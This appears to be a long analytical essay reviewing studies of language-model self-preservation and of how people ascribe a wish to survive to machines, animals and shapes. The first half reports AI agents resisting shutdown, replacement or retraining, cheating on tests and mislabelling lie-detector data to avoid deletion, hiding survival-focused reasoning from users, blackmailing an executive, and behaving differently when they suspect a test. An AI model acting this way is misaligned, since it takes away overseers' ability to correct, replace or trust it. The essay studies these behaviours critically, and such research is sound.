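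Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as anything an agent does to stop, delay or undo a person's decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, even if it acts for the sake of its task. By this definition, 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Anthropic models of the same generation also differed greatly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest. No rate is therefore typical of language models, and the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

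The definition also covers some mild behaviour. In 43% of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person. The judge counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but a cautious employee might do the same.

Much of the self-preserving behaviour was inaction. In the 12 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, the agent had to take the unwelcome step itself. It often agreed, then turned to other work or let the conversation end, and 82% of self-preservation cases prevented the outcome. When they changed the scenarios so that the step would happen unless the agent intervened, self-preservation was slightly more common (35% against 30%), but fewer than half of those cases prevented the step. An agent that loses track of its instructions will also fail to switch itself off, and Zhang and colleagues admit that some of the apparent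 self-preservation came from limited ability.

### The agent's own fate or its task

Agents gave their own fate as the main reason in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. These figures alone show little about motives, because a model can give a reason that had no influence on what it did. Changing the scenario and seeing which cases disappear is more informative. The table gives approximate shares of all episodes in the 12 scenarios and their variants.

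| Version of the scenario | Self-preservation that cites the agent's own fate | Self-preservation that cites the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with permanent deletion | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work is safe without the agent | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each step in turn | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts people at risk first | 11% | 6% |

When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, most of the cases in which it cited its own fate disappeared, but none of those in which it cited the task did. When the work was safe without the agent, most of the cases in which it cited the task disappeared, but none of those in which it cited its own fate did. This suggests that talk about deletion was not just another way of talking about unfinished work, since both kinds of case should then have become rarer once the work was safe.

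Part of the drop from 10% to 3% is unsurprising, because an agent not facing deletion has less reason to mention it. The effect on actions is better evidence. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The effect again varied by model, as the share fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

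Some models write out their thinking before they answer, and Zhang and colleagues saved this text for three of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned its own survival in 45 to 67% of episodes in most versions of the scenarios, but in only 4% when it faced restriction. In 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, the thinking was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. The thinking of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was mostly about the users who depended on it.

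### The matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues also wrote four pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but the consequences differ. The table gives the share of episodes in which agents resisted or cheated.

| Decision | The agent bears the cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts that will train a lie detector for AI systems | 21%, when it will monitor the agent | 7%, when it will monitor another agent or an employee |
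| Answer a knowledge test honestly | 24%, when a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5%, when the score changes nothing |
| Apply a cost-cutting rule | 51%, when the rule removes the agent | 64%, when it removes an ordinary tool |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 10%, when nobody else needs the memory | 54%, when it holds a free clinic's only notes |

The transcripts and the knowledge test suggest that agents sometimes act against a change because it affects them, but the results for the clinic's notes suggest that concern for other people can matter much more. In that scenario, telling the person about the notes would have been enough, and the judge counted only keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation.

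The cost cut is the most useful comparison for the question of survival, because its two versions differ only in whether the agent or an ordinary tool will disappear. Agents bent the rule at least as often for the tool (64%) as for themselves (51%), though the difference could be chance. Without the tool version, the 51% would probably have been taken for a strong survival drive.

The other pairs test survival less directly than they seem to. The transcripts concern monitoring, which an agent can survive. In the knowledge test, the agent faces deletion in one version and no consequence in the other, so the results do not show whether agents would also cheat to prevent another system's deletion. Agents asked to shut down a related agent, such as another copy of the same model, did often intervene to prevent it. The pairs are good evidence that consequences for the agent can change what it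 does, but much weaker evidence that it places special value on its own existence.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

Earlier studies explained resistance to shutdown without supposing that models value their own continued existence. According to *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 interfered in 79 of 100 early runs when it was not instructed to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Chin concludes that the behaviour follows from the goal and the available actions, not from an inner will to exist. Zhang and colleagues report a result that fits this conclusion less well. When Schlatter's group told models that they would never run again, sabotage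 rose modestly in those that already showed it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for an even simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The model could not both obey the shutdown and finish the maths. They counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

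| Instructions | Compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setup is very probably below 0.3%. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini.

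This is strong evidence that confusion about priorities caused most of the resistance in that experiment. It does not prove that the models had no tendency to preserve themselves, since soldiers who want to live also obey dangerous orders. In the comments on the post, one critic argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would interfere with their goal, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. Someone replied that reasoning about the particular task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to stay on. Google DeepMind's researchers allow for a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this setup is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

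The prospect of deletion made no difference in the maths experiment but doubled the rate of blocking in SurvAIval. This may be because the instructions in the maths experiment set the agent's priorities, whereas the person in SurvAIval left the decision to the agent and then stayed silent. The prospect of deletion may influence an agent's choice mainly when nothing else determines it.

Biyani and colleagues tested agents on more ordinary work by inserting requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and letting the agent check whether each request was genuine. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions from real developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed the most self-preservation in SurvAIval, refused in at most 1.1% of tests in any of these three sets. A strong general drive to keep running should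 have appeared in both studies, though ending a coding session is a much smaller threat than deletion.

Agents mostly gave reasons about the work or about whether the request was real. Some treated a warning about their budget as a deadline. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three settings, agents refused least often when the message said that the task had been cancelled, as one would expect if they stay on to finish their work. However, Biyani and colleagues had no category for reasons about the agent's own fate, so their percentages cannot show how often agents mentioned it.

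Some refusals were probably sensible, because a stranger can easily switch off an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop. When agents had no way to check a request, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of tests on one benchmark, up from none. But when Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the files agents were reading, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

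### Bias toward oneself

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, checking models' answers for inconsistency. Each of 23 models had to decide 1,000 times whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. The model saw the same test scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its possible successor. A model that goes by the scores should give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it has that role, but replacing it when it has the role of the successor.

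Thirteen of the models had rates above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models brought up switching costs when playing the current system but dismissed them as trivial in the other role. The bias was worst when the successor was less than two points better, which made either answer easy to defend. This fits the suggestion that an agent's own fate affects its decision most when no other consideration settles it.

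A model could get a high inconsistency rate just by arguing for whichever side it is on. The successor also recommends itself, even though it is not about to lose anything. Migliarini and colleagues therefore asked the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. The successor's answers were closer to the outsider's than the current system's were, which suggests that resistance to replacement caused more of the inconsistency than self-promotion did. However, the outsider had no role to play, so the result could still reflect loyalty to an assigned role.

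Small changes in the prompt had large effects. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7% when the prompt described the successor as a further-trained version of the current system, and to 3.2% when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. Another version, which does not write out its reasoning first, still had a rate of 32.1% with the same instruction, so for that version at least, the bias does more than decide between otherwise equal options.

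A low rate of refusing replacement does not necessarily show good judgment either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Either model would have replaced it, so the difference looks more like a preference for its own developer's models than a fear of ceasing to exist.

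### Imitation of stories about AI

Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction in which computers refuse to be turned off. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 post that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (reproduced in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

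Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

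The new stories could have reduced misbehaviour even if the old ones did not cause it. Kutasov and colleagues also got very low rates of misbehaviour by training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas. The effect of the name is better evidence for imitation, because only the character changed while the threat stayed the same.

Two studies deliberately tried to produce self-preserving behaviour. For one of them, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy used written answers to train a small Qwen model to argue for its own continuation. They then tested it in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant, and a user repeatedly asked it for a short note about an account migration. It kept recommending that the university leave it available,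 citing its knowledge of earlier problems. The tendency carried over most strongly when the training answers gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. The weaker comparison answers still mentioned practical losses, so the experiment does not show how training with reasons compares with training without any.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, rewarded five small models for humanlike answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" They trained other copies in the opposite direction by reversing the sign of the reward. They also describe work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on claims of consciousness. Those models then expressed sadness about shutdown, which did not appear in the training text.

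A modest amount of text can give a model a general habit of defending its own existence, even when its situation is no more dangerous than before. A goal learned by imitation can still be real, just as children who learn from their parents to fear traffic are really afraid of it. But the models' behaviour changed with the name of the character they were playing, whereas a child avoids cars no matter what the child is called.

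### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Rajamanoharan and Nanda saw signs of puzzle-solving. Of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown, 89% contained speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Anthropic's blackmail study instead suggests better behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the samples in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called it an evaluation.

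In at least 95% of the SurvAIval episodes with saved thinking, Kimi K3 and a newer Qwen model wrote that they were probably in a test. They still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of those episodes, respectively. In one check, telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that test awareness is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour, which seems right. But if the models believed that nothing real was at stake, their behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do under a threat they believed was real.

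The coding sessions from real developers look less like tests than the two benchmarks do. Biyani and colleagues had other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The developer sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as genuine transcripts (0.81), whereas the two benchmarks scored at least 0.95. Refusals were rare in the developer sessions, but nobody threatened those agents with deletion.

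In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 earlier studies. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible" and gave no study a high mark for how well its results would carry over to real use. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it does not assess the newer models in SurvAIval.

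### Gefter's denial of a will to survive

In April 2026 the science writer Amanda Gefter argued in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that no current AI system has a will to survive. Part of her argument concerns a story that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Gefter checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs, adding that "Nothing else matters". On this view, the chatbot cared about staying on only as a means to the goal people had given it.

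That is a fair criticism of the story, but it does not explain the matched pairs. Both versions of a pair ask for the same decision, so an instruction to do the job well cannot by itself explain why agents mislabelled transcripts in three times as many episodes when the lie detector would monitor the agents. Gefter says current systems show no evidence of goals of their own, which is too strong if a goal is just a pattern in behaviour. But the clinic's notes and the ordinary tool support her, because they show that behaviour that looks like a will to survive can have other causes.

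The rest of her argument comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, who told her that a machine would intrinsically care only if its parts depended on one another and could fail. He imagined a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but can overheat when it uses them. A language model has no such problem. In Gefter's words, "what it says has no bearing on what it is". The matched pairs don't affect this argument. Cheating on a knowledge test may prevent an agent's deletion, but it does nothing to build or repair the model. Jaeger's view that people supply an algorithm's objectives leads to a similar conclusion.

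Gefter goes further and infers that self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal as Hinton thinks. This confuses Di Paolo's theory, which is about what it takes to care about existing, with Hinton's argument, which is about what an agent has reason to do. Recharging is a subgoal for a cleaning robot whether or not the robot cares about anything. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to Hinton that a person fetching coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources. That counts against the most extreme predictions, but the person does wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road, and avoiding shutdown need not be more ambitious than that.

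### Which of the five readings the data reach

These experiments clearly support the claim that some language-model agents sometimes act to keep themselves running. They also support a limited form of the claim that continuing to run is a goal for these agents. In many cases it is a means to finishing a task, as Omohundro predicted. In others, agents seem to give some weight to avoiding deletion for its own sake, mainly when nobody has told them what to prioritize.

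The claim that the goal is the agent's own has much less support. It fails on Di Paolo's theory because nothing the agent does maintains the model it runs on. Dennett's more generous view requires only a reliable pattern in behaviour for a want, but the pattern here changes with the wording of an instruction, the name of a character and the kind of work. A description of a model's instructions and training therefore predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to survive" does.

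Threats evidently prompt some of these agents to act, but the experiments do not measure feeling or show that the threats are bad for the agents. Models do represent their possible end, at least in words. Kimi K3 mentioned its own survival in its thinking in 97% of episodes but showed self-preservation in only 29%, so a model can consider its end and then accept it.

As with the OpenLife agents, it is also unclear what a shutdown would end, since the underlying model usually keeps running for other users. The Qwen3 models resisted replacement less when the successor was a further-trained version of the same system, even though this would also have ended the deployed version. Unlike a bacterium, which is bounded by its membrane, a language model may have boundaries that depend on how the prompt describes it.

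## Studies of how people ascribe a wish to survive

Both sides of this dispute appeal to what any sensible person would say. Jonas thought we recognise concern in other organisms because we are alive ourselves, while Rosenblueth and Wiener expected anyone to see that a car following a man down a road has a purpose. Psychologists and pollsters have asked people about moving shapes, robots, insects and AI systems. In one experiment, researchers also watched what people did when a robot begged not to be switched off.

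### Fear in a cardboard disc

For the best-known study of this kind, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. The triangles collide several times while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows the disc in, and the disc gets out when the small triangle opens the door. The two smaller shapes then circle the rectangle with the large triangle behind them and leave the screen, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

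Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds.

The researchers told another 36 women to treat the shapes as persons and asked them questions about the story, including why the disc went into the house. To that question, 33 of them answered that it was frightened, wanted protection or was getting out of the way of the fight. These answers are weaker evidence than the first group's, because the women had been told to see the shapes as persons and the question assumed a motive. But most of the first group had also described the disc as hiding, without being prompted to.

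Heider and Simmel thought the impression of hiding came mainly from the timing, since the disc goes in just as the triangles are fighting. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. Movement alone seems to be enough to make people see agents, while the order of events strongly affects which motives they see. According to *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), later researchers have identified basic visual properties that can make a shape seem alive.

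None of these viewers had to say whether the disc was really afraid. They may have called it afraid in the way people say that a cartoon mouse is afraid of a cartoon cat. Heider and Simmel themselves used the word "fight" for the triangles because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Dennett gives much the same reason for taking the intentional stance, but nobody concludes from it that the cardboard shapes want to live.

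### Experience and agency

People also distinguish between kinds of mind. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports online surveys in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a vegetative state, God and a sociable robot. Each survey asked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of a single capacity, such as feeling pain.

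Gray and her colleagues averaged the answers and looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two groups, "experience" (including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure) and "agency" (including self-control, memory and planning). The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, while God scored the other way round. Respondents rated the robot as having some agency and hardly any experience.

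A wish to survive was not among the capacities, and it doesn't fit entirely into either group, because fearing a danger counts as experience while foreseeing it and planning to avoid it count as agency. Someone who sees a robot as Gray's respondents did could easily believe that it would plan to stay switched on without believing that it would mind being switched off.

The number of groups depends partly on which characters and capacities the researchers choose. In 2017 the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues asked American adults to judge 40 capacities of either a beetle or a robot, and found that the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. People were much more willing to attribute bodily states such as hunger and pain to the beetle than to the robot. So at least when asked, many people attribute to an insect some of the states that matter most to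 survival.

### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

In these surveys the characters differ in both what they are and how they behave. Sytsma and Machery kept the behaviour the same in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009). About 600 people read a short story about either Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, or Timmy, an ordinary student. In one version, Jimmy or Timmy correctly moved a red box when told to. In another, the box gave him a strong electric shock, and he let go, moved away and did not try again. Readers then rated whether he had seen red or felt pain, from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes).

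| Average rating | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain | Student saw red | Student felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without training in philosophy | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| People with training in philosophy | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

People without philosophical training rated the student 3.6 points higher than the robot for feeling pain. Because the two behaved identically, the difference must come from what people believe about robots and students. The robot, Jimmy, learned to avoid shocks faster than most of Magee and Elwood's shore crabs did, but these participants did not consider that learning enough to show that he felt pain.

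Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people connect subjective experience with valence, and so deny a robot only the states that feel good or bad. In a follow-up, people were fairly willing to say that the robot, Jimmy, smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31), but unsure whether he smelled bananas (4.11) or vomit (4.15). Isoamyl acetate gives bananas much of their smell, so the answers depended on whether the name brought to mind something pleasant or disgusting. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma says he has since come to doubt this explanation.

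Critics object that people who say the robot "saw red" may mean only that it detected the colour. Sytsma (2018) disputes this in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*. When Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols let people choose among several descriptions, only 7 out of 25 chose "Jimmy saw green" for the robot. But only 57% said that Timmy, the student with normal eyesight, saw green, so the list of descriptions was probably flawed. When Sytsma repeated the test, 42% said that Jimmy saw the colour, and slightly more than half did when the wording was "saw the blue box". The dispute is about seeing, and both sides accept that most people deny that Jimmy feels pain.

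To explain why people see fear in a disc but no pain in a robot, the same critics suggest that a fast, automatic process responds to faces, certain kinds of movement and things that react to us, and inclines us to ascribe all sorts of mental states. Slower reflection can then overrule it, for instance with the common belief that robots have no feelings. Someone standing in front of a frightened-sounding robot has less time to reflect than someone filling in a questionnaire.

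### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) invited 85 volunteers, nearly all of them students, to spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to test a new algorithm. Each volunteer worked with the robot to plan a week of activities and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some volunteers and stuck to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly chose what it said from a script.

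A voice over the loudspeakers then told the volunteer, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half of the volunteers, the robot cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get bright again.

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is about 28 percentage points, although with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 42. Those who switched the robot off took about 10 seconds on average after an objection and 5 seconds without one. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike had no clear effect on the decision. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected, perhaps because they were surprised. They took 14 seconds on average, but their times varied very widely.

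The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Others said they had the choice, wondered whether it would go on talking, or were afraid of doing something wrong. So not everyone who left the robot on thought it wanted to stay on. Even those who mentioned its will may have been responding as they would to a polite request, without forming an opinion about whether the robot wanted anything. Horstmann and colleagues explain the result with the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines because, for most of human history, only humans talked.

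Still, 30 of the 43 people switched the robot off after it said it was scared. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, researchers told people to punish a robot's mistakes with electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, though many felt sorry for the robot. In the comparable version of Stanley Milgram's original experiment, where an actor pretended to be in pain, 40% went that high. A robot's plea can influence people, but most apparently give it less weight than a person's.

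### What the public and researchers believe about AI

Language models now produce far more convincing pleas than Nao did, but this has not persuaded most Americans that AI systems feel anything. In November 2026, 17% of 1,344 US adults thought that some current AIs were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). People became more inclined to ascribe emotions and feelings to AI between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 this had returned to its 2021 level. The institute surveyed different people each time, so the results can't show whether individuals changed their minds. But they count against the idea that people will see more feeling in machines the more they talk to them.

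Asking people for a probability gives a different impression. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience already existed. The median answers were 1% for researchers and 5% for the public, rising to 70% and 60% for the year 2100. A median of 5% means that at least half of the public respondents saw some chance that such systems already existed, which a pollster could truthfully report as "most people think AI might be conscious". Similar wording may partly explain the TweakTown headline *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'*, about a study in which most respondents granted chatbots "some degree of consciousness".

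How researchers recruit respondents also affects survey results. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found substantial differences in attitudes to AI between a nationally representative sample and people from Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants.

Surveys provide less evidence about whether people ascribe a wish to survive than about whether they ascribe feelings. The nearest evidence is in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, for which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults how far language models had each of 14 capacities. Answers about whether a model seeks power, has its own motivations and decides its own goals formed one group, separate from a group about feelings and another about abilities such as thinking analytically. Many people therefore judge whether a language model has its own goals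 separately from whether it feels anything. A wish to keep existing was not one of the 14 capacities, though it would presumably belong with the goals.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked what an AI would be entitled to if it had subjective experience. Only 49% of the public and 35% of researchers agreed that it should have rights such as access to energy, updates and maintenance, which are roughly what Jonas would call its needs. Those who didn't agree may still have thought that such an AI would want to continue, but that people should be free to switch it off.

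Surveys are less useful for studying views of animals when they group animals with machines. In May 2026, Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* put the share at 68% of 1,000 Americans. Someone thinking only of their dog would have agreed, so the poll provides no evidence about views of robots and very little about views of insects.

### When a plea or a silence is evidence

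All these studies are good evidence of how people use words like "afraid" and "wants" and what prompts them to, but they cannot settle whether a robot or an insect is afraid. For example, a survey finding that 17% of Americans think some AI is sentient doesn't establish whether any AI is.

People's impressions of fear can still be evidence about animals, even though viewers of Heider and Simmel's film saw fear in a cardboard disc. A deflationist might argue that such impressions are worthless as evidence because they do not depend on whether any fear is there. But people also see depth in flat paintings, and they are still right to trust their eyes at the top of a staircase. The disc looked frightened because two psychologists had moved it as a frightened person might move, whereas no one directs the movements of a deer running from a wolf.

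How much a cue is worth depends on how much likelier it is if the thing feels concern than if it doesn't:

strength of the cue = P(cue, if it feels concern) / P(cue, if it does not)

When this ratio is 1, the cue is not evidence either way. Nao's plea has a ratio of exactly 1 because the experimenters scripted it, so the robot would have said it whatever it felt. The ratio is harder to estimate for a language model, but it is probably not far above 1, since such models learn from what people have written about death.

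A hermit crab's silence is likewise no evidence that it feels nothing, because it cannot beg, has no face that people can read, and would be just as silent if the shocks hurt it terribly. People who judge by speech and facial expression will therefore tend to attribute too much feeling to a talking machine and too little to a crab. Elwood and Appel had to look for a less obvious cue, the voltage at which a crab gives up its shell.
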